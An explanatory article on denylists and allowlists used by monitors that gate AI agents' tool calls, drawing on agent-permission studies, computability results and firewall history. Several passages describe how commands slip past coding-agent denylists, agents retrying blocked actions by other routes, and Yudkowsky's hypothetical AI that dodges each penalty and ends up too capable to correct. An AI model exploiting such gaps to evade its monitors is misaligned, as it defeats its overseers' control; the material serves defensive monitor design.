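# Denylists and Allowlists as Rules for AI Systems That Monitor Agents

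## What are denylists and allowlists, and how does an AI monitor use them?

A denylist forbids the actions it lists and permits all others, while an allowlist permits only the actions it lists. Computer security has long used both, mostly under the older names blacklist and whitelist. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), published by the US standards agency NIST, contrasts antivirus software, which blocks known bad activity and permits the rest, with whitelisting tools, which "permit known good activity and block all other".

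Lawyers faced the choice between denylists and allowlists before engineers did. One legal maxim is that everything not forbidden is allowed, and its opposite is that everything not allowed is forbidden. The English judge John Laws applied the first to private citizens and the second to public bodies, which traditionally had only the powers that the law gave them. But in 2011 Parliament gave English local authorities a general power to act, which in effect moved them from the second maxim to the first.

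AI agents act on their own, so somebody has to decide in advance which of their actions to allow.

### How a proposed action reaches a verdict

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work through a task step by step, choosing the steps itself. For example, when an agent that answers an online shop's customers decides to give a refund, it writes a tool call, which is a short structured message that names a tool and fills in its arguments, such as `issue_refund(order=5512, amount=40)`. Ordinary software around the model then carries out the call. A monitor can sit between the model and this software. It is a program or a second model that checks the agent's actions and can block them or raise an alarm. The written rules it applies are its policy.

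The software holds the refund call and sends it to the monitor, perhaps with the conversation that led up to it. The monitor compares the call with the policy, and if it passes the call, the software issues the refund and reports the result to the agent. If the monitor blocks the call, the agent gets a refusal and can try something else. The monitor can also refer the call to a person, and the software holds it until they answer. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells such a monitor as a gateway between the agent and its remote tools. The gateway blocks every call unless a policy allows it, but it can only block calls that go through it.

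How often a monitor must make a decision depends on what else limits the agent. Coding agents usually run in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that restricts which files and network addresses they can reach. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 went to a separate reviewing agent, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, any permission system must define what the agent can touch and when it must ask. The sandbox defines the first, and lists of rules can define either.

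A monitor that blocks actions has to finish before the action runs, so speed is a hard constraint. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy et al., 2026) describes a monitor for Uber's customer-facing agents that had to answer in under 100 milliseconds; the chosen model took a median of 95 milliseconds. The monitor checks the customer's request before the agent sees it and the agent's reply before the customer sees it, but it does not inspect the tool calls in between. It could therefore detect a forbidden refund only if the reply mentioned it, after the refund had been issued.

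Other monitors review the record afterwards. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade publication, OpenAI has a system that reviews its internal coding agents' sessions within 30 minutes of their end, grades what it finds by severity and alerts staff. This kind of monitor has more time and can see the whole session, but it cannot prevent anything that happened in it. Both lists still apply, but they flag actions instead of stopping them. A denylist flags any action that matches an entry, and an allowlist flags any action that matches none. A mistaken flag takes up some of an investigator's time, whereas a mistaken block would have left a customer waiting.

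### Rules plus a default

The definitions can be made exact. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, a study of the denylists that people write for coding agents, treat a deny-rule as a function that takes a command with its arguments and returns true or false. The denylist blocks the command if at least one rule returns true. The same definition works for any action *x*, and an allowlist needs only the verdicts swapped:

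- Denylist *D*: block *x* if *r*(*x*) is true for some rule *r* in *D*; otherwise pass it.
- Allowlist *A*: pass *x* if *r*(*x*) is true for some rule *r* in *A*; otherwise block it.

What follows "otherwise" is the default rule, which fixes what happens to an action that no entry covers.

Any allowlist is logically equivalent to some denylist. Let *X* be the set of all actions the agent could take and *P* the set it may take. An allowlist of *P* and a denylist of everything in *X* outside *P* return the same verdict on every action. That denylist could be written in a single line, "block anything that is not in *P*", but this would be the same allowlist with its default rule written as an entry.

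In practice, the two kinds of list differ first in what people can write down. If *P* is three kinds of action, the rest of *X* is everything else the agent's tools could ever do, and nobody can list that. *P* can be hard to list too. Pal and colleagues also divide every possible request to the agent into an allowed set and a blocked set, but they acknowledge that neither set can be enumerated, because people can phrase requests in an unbounded number of ways. Their lists describe kinds of request instead. Any real list therefore only approximates the split its author had in mind, and the default rule decides the cases the list doesn't cover.

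The number of those cases also grows over time, since *X* is not fixed. Suppose an allowlist and a denylist agree on every action available to an agent today, and tomorrow a developer connects a new tool without revising either list. The two lists will then disagree about every call to that tool that neither list covers.

The default rule is worth checking directly, because a list's name does not always indicate it. In *AgentTrustCI* (2026), which presents a test tool for agents written in Java, an empty allowlist imposes no restriction. Under the rules in AWS's *Policy authoring guide*, an engine with no policies denies everything. Deleting the last allowlist entry in AgentTrustCI would therefore let an agent call any tool that a separate denylist doesn't block, while deleting the last policy in the AWS engine would stop the agent from calling any tool.

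### A support agent, written both ways

Suppose the shop decides that its support agent may read orders, refund up to $100 on an order, and email the customer on the order. The allowlist is close to a transcript of that decision:

- Read an order.
- Refund $100 or less on an order.
- Email the customer on the order.
- *Default: stop anything else.*

For the denylist, the shop has to think about what could go wrong. A reasonable first attempt might be:

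- Do not refund more than $100 on an order.
- Do not email anyone except the customer on the order.
- Do not delete an order.
- *Default: let anything else pass.*

The lists agree on the cases their author had in mind. But the agent might also take two actions that neither list mentions. In the first, someone in the chat persuades the agent to change another customer's delivery address, so that customer's parcel goes to the wrong place. In the second, a customer asks for a copy of a lost invoice, and the agent uses a separate billing tool to send it.

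| Proposed action | Should it pass? | Denylist | Allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $40 | Yes | Passes | Passes |
| Refund $250 | No | Stopped | Stopped |
| Change another customer's delivery address | No | Passes: a miss | Stopped |
| Resend an invoice | Yes | Passes | Stopped: a false block |

A miss, also called a false negative or false approval, is an action that the monitor should have stopped but let through. A false block, or false positive, is a legitimate action that the monitor stopped. In this example, each list results in one error, and both errors come from the default rule.

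Either error is easy to fix once somebody notices it, by adding a line about addresses to the denylist or one about invoices to the allowlist. The allowlist error comes to light sooner, because the customer without an invoice complains within minutes. The customer whose parcel went astray finds out days later, and nothing in the monitor's log marks the call as unusual, since no rule matched it.

The two kinds of error need separate rates. Pal and colleagues divide misses by the number of actions that should have been stopped, and false blocks by the number of legitimate actions. These two totals can differ enormously. If the support agent proposes 10,000 actions a day, 20 of them harmful, a monitor with a 5% miss rate and a 1% false block rate will let through about one harmful action a day and stop about 100 harmless ones. So a monitor with a low false block rate can still make most of its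 errors on legitimate actions. Whether those errors matter more than the one miss depends on how much harm the miss does.

Both rates depend on someone deciding what should have been stopped, which is sometimes a product decision. Uber's system lets each agent's owner decide how to handle harmless requests unrelated to the agent's job. If a customer asks a ride-booking assistant about a medical symptom, an answer counts as a miss only if the owner wanted such requests blocked.

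### Asking a person

A monitor can avoid the choice in the table above by sending actions that match neither list to an evaluator, rather than passing or stopping them by default. Chen and Lin find the same basic arrangement across agents that run commands on a user's computer. A denylist first rejects whatever matches it, and an allowlist lets through what is plainly harmless. Everything else forms an implicit third list and goes to the evaluator, which is typically the user and in some newer designs a language model. The idea predates AI agents. The Sedgewick guide describes a "graylist" of items not yet known to be good or bad, and lists prompting the user as one way to handle them.

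Under this arrangement, both of the support agent's unlisted actions would go to a supervisor, who would presumably refuse the address change and approve the invoice. The answer can also become a rule. In Anthropic's sample permission prompt for its coding agent, Claude Code, the agent asks to run `npm test`, a command that runs a project's tests. Besides yes or no, the user can choose "Yes, and don't ask again" for commands of that form. The software then saves a new allow rule, so the allowlist grows from cases that have come up.

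All of this relies on the person reading the question. Chen and Lin cite data in which users approved 93% of such requests, and they conclude that the third list largely turns into an allowlist. That may be a little strong, since users would also approve most requests if most were harmless. Still, where people do approve by reflex, an "ask" rule lets through the same actions as a "pass" rule, only more slowly.

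An action can match more than one list, and products handle this differently. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex applies the most restrictive matching rule. The order in which Claude Code checks its rules has the same effect. In Docker's documented agent configuration, deny rules also come first, but allow rules take precedence over ask rules. A command on both the allow and ask lists would therefore wait for the user's approval in Codex but could run without it under Docker's rules.

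### Pattern rules and sentence rules

The entries so far are in plain English and don't specify how a monitor applies them. A monitor can apply either kind of list in two quite different ways.

A pattern rule is a test that a program runs on the text or values of a call. In an AWS example similar to the shop's, a rule permits one named user to call the refund tool when `context.input.amount < 500`, and any call without a matching permit is denied. The program always returns the same verdict on the same input, and anyone who can read the rule can predict that verdict. But the rule is only as good as its match to what its author intended. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* (Cedar is the language these rules are written in) states a requirement for refunds of "$500 or less" but enforces it with `amount < 500`, which wrongly excludes a refund of exactly $500.

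Pattern rules for commands match the command's text, not its effect on the computer. In Claude Code, the rule `Bash(ls *)` covers the program `ls`, which lists files. Anthropic points out that without the space before the asterisk, the rule also covers `lsof`, a different program whose name also begins with `ls`. This dependence on spelling is one reason prohibitions leave gaps.

A sentence rule is written in ordinary language, and an LLM judge, a language model that reads a policy and an action and returns a verdict, decides whether it applies. Uber's monitor works this way, with both lists written as descriptions. OpenAI's reviewing agent also takes into account what the user asked for, so it can approve a risky command that the user explicitly requested. A pattern matched against the command's text cannot do this. Trębacz and colleagues write that, compared with traditional security systems,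 their reviewer "sacrifices determinism for expressivity".

Some systems translate the sentences of a written policy into rules that a program can check. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a compiler that does this and prints each rule beside the sentence it came from. Some of the rules block a call while a condition holds, and others block it until a condition is met.

The support agent shows how much can hang on the difference. As a pattern, the refund entry might permit calls to `issue_refund` with an amount of at most 100. Two refunds of $60 on the same order both satisfy it. A judge that reads "refund up to $100 on an order" and can see the first refund has good grounds to stop the second. (A program can catch this too, if it keeps a history: AWS now supports conditions on what happened earlier in a session. But somebody has to think of writing the condition.)

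The invoice is less clear. A pattern allowlist that names three other tools blocks the call to the billing tool because that tool isn't on the list. Under the sentence "email the customer on the order", a judge might well count a resent invoice as an email to that customer and allow it, but another judge, or the same one on another day, might not. With sentence rules, the judge has to interpret the list to decide whether an action is unlisted, and the default rule takes effect only once the judge has decided that no sentence applies.

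## Why do lists of prohibitions leave gaps?

The shop's denylist let the address change through because its author hadn't thought of that harm. A denylist can also let through a harm its author did think of, because an agent can often cause the same harm in several ways and the list may not include them all.

### One effect, many actions

A pattern rule matches the literal text of a command, request or message, but its author cares about the action's effect on the world or on a computer's state. For example, a team that wants to keep its coding agent from displaying a file of passwords might write a rule that blocks the usual command for displaying files whenever it names that file. But a typical computer has many other programs that can display the file, including some that people mainly use for something else, and the rule matches none of them. Antivirus signatures, which match known pieces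 of malicious code, have the same limitation.

Chen and Lin give exact definitions for this. They treat an operation as a function *o* that turns one state of some part of the computer, such as its files, into another. A command with its arguments performs *o* if running it takes that part from state *s* to state *o*(*s*). How the command works internally doesn't matter. On a given computer:

- A denylist blocks *o* if it blocks at least one command that performs *o*.
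- It blocks *o* fully if it blocks every command that performs *o*.
- It blocks *o* incompletely if it blocks at least one such command and passes at least one other.

To block an operation fully, a denylist's author has to know every command on the computer that can perform it. An allowlist blocks the operation if none of the commands it permits can perform it, so its author only has to check the entries on the list. This takes much less time but isn't always easy, because an entry for a versatile program may permit many different operations.

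Chen and Lin examined 1,709 real denylists for coding agents and found that most of the lists that blocked an operation did so incompletely. The share ranged from 69.0% to 98.6%, depending on the operation. Lists against reading a file needed an average of 217 more commands to block it fully.

The percentages depend on the study's assumption that someone who blocks one command for deleting a file wants to prevent that deletion by any means. Some people may only have wanted to stop a particular command that their agent kept misusing. The number of missing commands is a lower bound, because a sandbox test confirmed each one counted and the language model that proposed the candidates may have overlooked others.

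Even lists maintained by experts can have gaps. Claude Code's automatic mode has a built-in list of programs that can run arbitrary code, so that a user's allow rules can't silently approve them. Anthropic's developers maintain this list, but Chen and Lin found that it omitted a program of this kind that comes with every common Linux distribution.

Lists leave gaps partly because their authors don't know the less common programs. For most of the seven file operations in the study, less widely used programs were more likely to get past the lists. Chen and Lin also suggest that authors knowingly leave versatile programs off their lists to keep them available for harmless work. Programs that could perform several of the operations got past a median of 664 lists, against 281 for programs that could perform only one. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a program that performs more operations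 has more chances to get past a list, whatever the author intended. But authors do face a dilemma, since blocking a versatile program outright also stops its legitimate uses.

### What no program can decide

A monitor could not always enforce a rule that prohibits the effect instead, by blocking anything that would display the passwords. A coding agent can write new programs and run them, so the monitor would have to work out from a program's code what the program will do. Two proofs show that no monitor can do this correctly for every program. They also apply to an LLM judge, since a language model is a program.

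The simpler proof is about computer viruses, programs that infect other programs by copying themselves into them. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, supposes that somebody has built a detector *D* that examines any program's code and always reports correctly whether the program is a virus. Somebody else can then write a program *V* that does the following:

1. Run *D* on *V*'s own code.
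2. If *D* reports a virus, infect nothing.
3. If *D* reports no virus, infect another program.

If the detector *D* classifies the program *V* as a virus, *V* infects nothing and so isn't one. If *D* classifies *V* as not a virus, *V* infects another program and so is one. *D* is wrong in both cases, and the same construction works against any detector, so no detector is right about every program.

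Three decades earlier, Rice (1953) had proved a much more general result in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. In modern terms, Rice's theorem is that, for any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself. A monitor can easily check whether a program contains the word "delete", but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever delete a file.

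The reason goes back to the halting problem. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually finish or run forever. In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans extends this result to virus detectors. He takes any program *P*, redirects everything it writes to a temporary copy of the files so that *P* can't infect the real ones, and adds an instruction at the end that infects a file. The combined program reaches that instruction only if *P* finishes, so a perfect virus detector would also reveal whether *P* finishes, which Turing showed to be impossible. The argument also applies if the added instruction deletes a file or sends out a password.

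Some simple programs are hard to classify. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is harmless exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open question when the paper was written. Tests of up to a million steps found no violation. Watching the program would prove it unsafe if it ever performed the forbidden action, but could never prove it safe. A monitor has to stop watching at some point and give an answer, and if the program has done nothing wrong by then, the default rule determines that answer.

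Adding "or anything equivalent" to each entry of a denylist doesn't close the gaps. For any dangerous program, infinitely many others behave exactly like it. Franco and Gershenson (2026) use Rice's theorem in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* to show that no algorithm can always tell whether a program is one of them.

Evans warns against overstating such results. They show that every detector must fail on some program, but a detector could still be right nearly all the time. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on programs designed to contradict their own checker, and concluded that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical".

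The proofs also assume a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so a checker could in principle run a program until it finished or returned to an earlier state. This is infeasible in practice because even 16 kilobytes of memory can be in 2^131,072 different states. Franco and Gershenson show that with limits on an agent's context and running time, its safety becomes decidable but remains intractable in general.

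The theorems matter only where an agent can run its own programs. The shop's refund tool takes an order number and an amount, and a monitor can tell from those two values what a call will do.

Even for coding agents, most gaps in real denylists exist because finding them would require reading a great many help pages, not because it would require solving an undecidable problem. Chen and Lin checked short help pages that describe the common uses of each program. When a page mentioned an operation, the program provided a way past some list in 40.1% of cases, compared with 5.7% when the page did not mention it.

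### Safety at the price of refusals

A checker can avoid deciding the hard cases if only one of its two answers has to be reliable. Georgia Tech's lecture notes *Static Program Analysis* explain how this works for tools that examine code without running it. Such a tool computes a set that is certain to include every state the program can reach, but may also include states it can't. If the set contains no harmful state, the program is safe, but if it does contain one, the tool can't determine whether the program can reach it.

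For example, *x* + (−*x*) is always zero. But a tool that tracks only signs treats it as a positive number plus a negative number, which could add up to anything. If a nonzero result counted as harmful, the tool would raise a false alarm.

A monitor can use a tool like this as an allowlist, running only the programs that the tool shows to be safe. If the tool has no errors, no harmful program gets through. But the monitor must refuse some harmless programs, because otherwise it would separate harmful from harmless programs perfectly, which Rice's theorem rules out. A monitor can instead use a denylist that blocks only programs it can show to be harmful. It then never blocks a harmless program, but it must let some harmful ones through.

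Extending the allowlist reduces refusals of permitted programs but does not end them. Pérez-Acle proves that any checkable list *n* bits long that admits no forbidden program leaves out some permitted program only about *n* bits long. However, a monitor usually must admit some programs, must refuse others, and could treat the rest either way. It then needs only a checkable list that contains everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse. A team that writes an allowlist therefore has to work out which actions its agent must be able to take.

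Linux has used a cautious checker of this kind for years. Administrators can load small programs, called eBPF programs, into the kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system, so a bug there could crash the whole machine. Before a program runs, a verifier analyses it and accepts it only if every path the verifier explores passes the safety checks. In *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025) examined 72 changes that developers of popular eBPF projects had made to get programs past the verifier. The original program was safe in all 72 cases. In 27 of them, developers had to split a program because it exceeded the verifier's limits on size and complexity. The developers of one caching system needed seven programs for a design that called for two.

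Wrongly blocking something can also do serious damage. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) cites an incident in which a machine restarted, its valid networking programs were rejected, and an entire cluster of machines lost its connections.

The verifier could avoid some of these false rejections without becoming less cautious. Vishwanathan and colleagues trace one group of them to a flaw that made the verifier keep analysing branches that could never run, and their repair adds only about 1.5% to the verifier's work. Jia and colleagues picked their 72 cases because the verifier had caused trouble, so the cases don't show how often it rejects safe programs. But each rejection took up a programmer's time, and an agent whose harmless program is refused likewise has to rewrite it or give up.

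### Agents that try again

How much a gap matters depends on what the agent does after a rule blocks a command. Suppose a coding agent occasionally deletes files it should have kept, and out of habit uses the same command in 90% of these mistakes. If it doesn't try anything else when blocked, a rule against that command prevents 90% of the mistakes. Each further rule prevents the share of mistakes that the agent would have made with the command it blocks.

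An agent is more likely to get through if it looks for another route after each block. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of finding a route that the list leaves open, the chance of getting through within *k* attempts is 1 − 0.9^*k*, which is 27% for three attempts and 88% for twenty. Closing more routes lowers the chance per attempt, but an agent that keeps trying needs only one open route that it is able to find, so limiting the number of attempts also helps.

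An agent can behave like this without hostile intent, just because it has a task to finish. Codex looked for another route after some of the denials in OpenAI's snapshot, and the routes it found were safer. If an agent instead found a route that had the same harmful effect as the denied action but took a form that no rule matched, the denylist would miss it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, named this problem in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*. He describes an AI that picks whichever option scores highest by some criterion. When its programmers see it pick a harmful option *X*, they add a penalty for *X*. The AI then picks the best remaining option, which is likely to be one very similar to *X* that just escapes the penalty, because whatever gave *X* a high score probably gives similar options one too. According to *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning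 patches*, a later post on the problem, the new option may be just as dangerous.

Yudkowsky imagines an AI with the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage, but as it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for that, and it turns to cocaine. They penalise all the prohibited drugs, and it thinks about inventing a new one. They penalise giving people drugs by force, and it soon wants to pay humans to do so. After a few more patches the AI goes back to the garbage and all seems well, but the patches cover only the options it has come up with so far. Later, when it is too capable for anyone to change it against its will, it finds it can get the same result by altering people's brains.

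The argument has three preconditions. The AI must be searching for whatever serves its goal, the possible actions must be too many and too varied for anyone to check every action similar to a forbidden one, and the programmers must be unable to specify exactly what they value. In tic-tac-toe, a ban on playing in the center leaves no gap, because anyone can check that no other square is equivalent to it. Chess is too complicated for that, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so its programmers don't have to ban bad moves one by one. For richer settings, Yudkowsky concludes that an AI should choose among approved kinds of strategy rather than anything not yet forbidden.

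Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed with much of this in the comments on Arbital but doubted it would matter much. He expected an AI built to maximise an explicit goal, with penalties for known bad solutions, to be unworkable for many other reasons, so reasonable developers would not build one. Yudkowsky replied that advanced agents would probably end up maximising something over a rich set of options, even if their designers did not intend this.

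Unlike the penalties in this story, a monitor's denylist blocks actions without changing how the agent scores them. An agent that had reason to pursue the forbidden result before the block will still have that reason afterwards. But an agent built on a language model may also understand the purpose of a refusal and stop to ask the user, as Codex sometimes did. The value of a denylist depends heavily on how often agents stop to ask rather than keep pursuing the result, and OpenAI's snapshot contains far too few denials to show this.

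### When a denylist is enough

Denylists suit harms that are few, stable and easy to name. If the shop's agent can delete an order only through a tool called `delete_order`, a single rule against that tool blocks deletion until a developer connects another tool that can delete orders. Even on an ordinary computer, some operations are much easier to cover than others. In Chen and Lin's study, lists against changing a file's permissions needed three more commands on average, compared with 217 for reading a file.

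Denylists also stop common accidents with little effort. Chen and Lin count a list as failing if a single command gets past it, and they assume an adversary who knows the whole list and controls which commands the agent proposes. An agent that merely makes mistakes would presumably use common commands most of the time, and people who write denylists tend to include those. So a list that fails the study's test could still prevent most accidents, although the study doesn't measure this. Deletion may be an exception, because a program's popularity there made almost no difference to whether it got past the lists. Still, a few rules take minutes to write, and they leave the agent free to do useful work that nobody anticipated.

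A prohibition covers far more when it applies where the effect happens. If the operating system refuses every program access to the password file, nobody has to list the programs that could display it. Evans points out that the impossibility proofs don't rule out this approach, since it interrupts harmful behaviour without predicting it. Defining which behaviour is harmful is still difficult. Cohen gives the example of a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself meets his definition of a virus, even though it is doing what its users want.

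## What happened when firewalls and antivirus software faced the same choice?

Computer scientists argued for allowlists half a century before anyone had to restrict an AI agent. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published a tutorial on protecting information in shared computers, which included eight design principles. One of them, fail-safe defaults, is that a system should deny access unless a rule explicitly permits it.

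Saltzer and Schroeder cared about how people discover mistakes. Someone wrongly blocked by a permission list will complain, like the shop's customer without an invoice, but in normal use nobody notices an omission from a prohibition list. So if two lists start with equally many omissions, the permission list will improve faster. Saltzer and Schroeder also expected the designers of any large system to give some parts too little thought, and they wanted those parts to deny access by default.

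This argument covers only entries missing from a permission list. A list can also contain an entry that permits more than its author meant, and because that mistake doesn't cause a refusal, no one complains. Saltzer and Schroeder claimed only that mistakes in permission lists *tend* to end in refusal. Many later mistakes in firewall rules let unintended traffic through instead.

### How a packet filter works

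A firewall controls the traffic between networks, most often between an organisation's own network and the internet. The traffic travels in packets. Each packet normally carries the addresses of the sending and receiving machines and two port numbers, which indicate the program at each end. Mail servers normally listen on port 25 and web servers on port 80. The simplest kind of firewall, a packet filter, checks the addresses and port numbers but not the packet's contents.

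Cheswick and Bellovin (1994), in *Firewall Gateways*, give an example. An organisation wants to receive mail from outside, but only at one gateway machine, and it wants none from a site called SPIGOT, which keeps trying to send several gigabytes at a time. The filter looks like this:

| Action | Our machine | Our port | Their machine | Their port |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | any | any | SPIGOT | any |
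| Allow | gateway | 25 | any | any |
| *Block (default)* | any | any | any | any |

The filter tries the rules from the top and applies the first one that matches. Mail from SPIGOT matches the first rule, so the filter drops it. Mail from any other site to the gateway matches the second rule and gets in. An outsider's attempt to log in to an employee's workstation matches neither, so the filter applies the last rule, which every rule set has even if nobody writes it. The order matters because SPIGOT's mail would get through if the first two rules were swapped.

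The table is an allowlist that contains one prohibition. Cheswick and Bellovin state their general philosophy as "all that is not expressly permitted is prohibited", so the SPIGOT rule is needed only because the rule below it permits mail from everyone.

Cheswick and Bellovin next describe an allow rule that looks obvious but is wrong. To let employees send mail out, an administrator might allow traffic between any inside machine and port 25 on any outside machine. But nobody inside controls what runs on port 25 of someone else's computer, so an intruder can start a connection from that port and reach any port on any inside machine. The corrected rule lets inside machines send packets to port 25 outside, but accepts packets coming back only if they carry a flag that marks them as part of an existing conversation. The original rule let intruders in because it checked the port number and not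 who started the connection. The same gap between surface form and effect lets commands get past denylists.

Some legitimate activity was hard to describe in a narrow rule. In FTP, a protocol for transferring files, the outside server opens a second connection back to a port that the inside machine picks, usually above 1023. A rule that accepts connections to all the high ports makes FTP work, but it also exposes any other service listening there, including X11, which displays windows on workstations. Cheswick and Bellovin advise against blocking only the high ports known to be dangerous, because new dangerous ones might appear without notice. They suggest modifying the FTP program so that the inside machine makes both connections. This changes the legitimate activity so that a narrow rule can describe it, although not every server supported the modified version.

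### Default denial becomes the standard

Marcus Ranum, who designed early firewalls, recalls in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005) that many administrators at first switched off a few incoming services, such as remote login, and let everything else through. He calls this "default permit" and ranks it as the dumbest idea. Second is "enumerating badness", the attempt to list everything harmful. He concedes that both made some sense when there were only about 15 well-known ways to break into a network, since an administrator could think about each one. He thinks they stopped making sense around 1992, when harmful things on the internet began to vastly outnumber legitimate ones. By the time he wrote, a typical antivirus package recognised more than 75,000 viruses, while he had about 30 legitimate programs on his own computer.

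One of Ranum's examples is a banking website. The client wanted a device in front of the site to divert known attacks. Ranum persuaded them to give the device a complete list of the site's correctly formed addresses and to divert all other requests to a locked-down server. He reports that the site has held up well. A single success reported by its own designer is weak evidence, but the example does show that such a list is possible for a website, because the organisation that builds the site can know every address on it.

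The objection Ranum heard most from executives was that their networks were too complicated for anyone to know all the programs in use. He replies that a chief technology officer without even a vague idea of what the technology is doing can't plan for capacity or disasters either. But an allowlist requires more than a vague idea. If it omits a program that three accountants use once a quarter, they can't do that work, whereas a capacity planner can overlook the program.

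Official guidance on firewalls matched Ranum's position. *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* (Scarfone and Hoffman, 2009), written for NIST, recommends that, because machines, networks, protocols and applications keep changing, firewalls block all traffic in either direction that the policy doesn't expressly permit. For example, under IPv6, a newer version of internet addressing, an organisation's assigned range can contain trillions of invalid addresses and only a few valid ones, so any list of the invalid ones has to be coarse.

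The recommendation has since become a requirement in some places. DISA's *Firewall Security Requirements Guide* (2025), from the agency that runs the US military's networks, requires a default policy of "Deny" for traffic between zones, and one of NIST's security requirements is to "deny all, permit by exception". Securosis, a security research firm, also recommends default denial because many attacks aim at unused ports, but notes that many organisations either lack such a policy or enforce it loosely.

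Even in the NIST guide, Scarfone and Hoffman accept a weaker version for outgoing traffic. They observe that most organisations let their staff use many applications on millions of outside machines, and so apply less strict policies in that direction. An organisation can list the few services it offers to outsiders, but it can't list in advance every site that an employee will have reason to visit.

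### What got through the permitted ports

A firewall that allows web browsing has to let traffic through to port 80, and a packet filter can't tell what that traffic contains. Scarfone and Hoffman mention instant messaging that runs over port 80. Anyone whose program has trouble getting past firewalls has a reason to use that port, including spyware developers. Scarfone and Hoffman write that threats have gradually moved from the lower layers of network traffic, where packet filters work, into the data that applications exchange, making firewalls less effective.

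Vendors responded with firewalls that inspect the contents of traffic, for example to check whether an email carries a forbidden type of attachment or whether the traffic on port 80 is really web traffic. Much of this inspection relied on lists of known attacks, so firewalls were again using a denylist, now to check traffic that the allowlist had let through. Ranum named "deep packet inspection" firewalls among the products built on enumerating badness.

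Firewalls that inspect contents still need a default rule for traffic they can't inspect. A firewall can't read encrypted traffic without the key, so the organisation has to decide in advance whether to let unreadable traffic through. One kind of firewall, the application-proxy gateway, needs a separate component for each type of traffic. Many vendors supply a generic component for types without their own. This lets a customer's new application work, but the gateway no longer checks much of that application's traffic. According to Scarfone and Hoffman, the generic component gives up many of the gateway's strengths because it lets traffic tunnel through.

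Prohibitions also caused false blocks. Attackers sometimes hide an attack by splitting it across packet fragments, so some administrators blocked all fragments. But private encrypted connections between offices can also produce fragments, and Scarfone and Hoffman describe blocked fragments as a common cause of trouble with these connections. Cheswick and Bellovin recommended blocking incoming calls to ports 6000 to 6100 to protect X11. They warned that blocking all traffic to those ports, not just incoming calls, might disrupt unrelated programs that happened to use a port in that range.

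The best figures on how well people wrote these rules come from *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2010). Avishai Wool checked 84 corporate rule sets from 2003 to 2005, covering two leading brands, for 36 types of error. He didn't know what each company had wanted to permit, so he looked for rules that broke widely accepted good practice. Some tests used a threshold. For example, a company has to let outsiders reach its web servers but rarely has hundreds of them, so he counted an error if outside web traffic could reach more than 256 addresses.

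The results were poor:

- More than 60% of the firewalls had a rule that let some source reach any destination with any service.
- 42% let in Microsoft's NetBIOS services, which many worms used to spread.
- More than 80% let over 256 inside addresses send mail directly to the outside. Wool (2009), in *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited*, a longer account of the same study, notes that this may be appropriate for a small company.

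If a firewall rule lets a source reach any destination with any service, the closing "block" rule never applies to that source. A firewall can therefore have the right default rule and still apply it to very little traffic.

These percentages probably overstate how bad firewalls were in general. The companies had bought software to audit their rules, some apparently because the rules had become hard to manage, and Wool co-founded the firm that sells the software. All 36 errors are overly broad permissions. An auditor who doesn't know what traffic a company needs can't tell whether its firewall is blocking legitimate traffic, so the study can't show whether the same rule sets were too strict elsewhere.

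Saltzer and Schroeder's argument suggests why broad permissions might accumulate. When a rule is too narrow, somebody complains and the administrator widens it, but nobody complains about a rule that is too broad, so it stays. If complaints are the main reason rules change, an allowlist will loosen over the years even though each change fixes a real problem. Wool's data can't confirm this, because he saw each rule set only once.

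He did find that complicated rule sets had more errors. For the Check Point firewalls in his sample, he defined complexity as

*FC* = (rules × network interfaces) + network objects,

where an object is a machine or group of machines that the rules can refer to. For the Cisco firewalls he used the number of lines in the configuration file, minus 50 for boilerplate. Across both brands, the number of error types was roughly 8 log₁₀(*FC*) − 10. This gives 14 of the 36 at a complexity of 1,000 and 22 at 10,000. Some of this increase would occur even if administrators made mistakes at a constant rate, since a longer list has more chances to contain each type of error at least once. For security, though, one bad rule may be enough. Wool recommends giving a new part of the network its own small firewall rather than adding more rules to the main one. Newer versions of the firewall software made no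 detectable difference.

### Antivirus software keeps the denylist

Antivirus software protects computers that, by default, run any program the user opens. Its oldest method is the signature, a pattern that identifies a known malicious file. The simplest signature is a hash, a short code computed from all the bytes in a file, so changing any byte almost certainly changes the hash. A more flexible signature is a sequence of bytes that appears in the malicious file and, the vendor hopes, in no legitimate one.

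An antivirus vendor can write a signature only after somebody has obtained a sample of the malware. The vendor analyses the sample, writes the signature, checks that it doesn't match harmless programs, and sends it to customers. Until the signature arrives, the malicious file is unlisted, so the computer runs it. Malware authors exploit this by producing variants. Altering one byte defeats a signature based on a hash. Encrypting the body of the program with a new key for each victim also defeats most signatures based on byte sequences, because only the small routine that decrypts the body has to stay unencrypted, and the author can vary that too.

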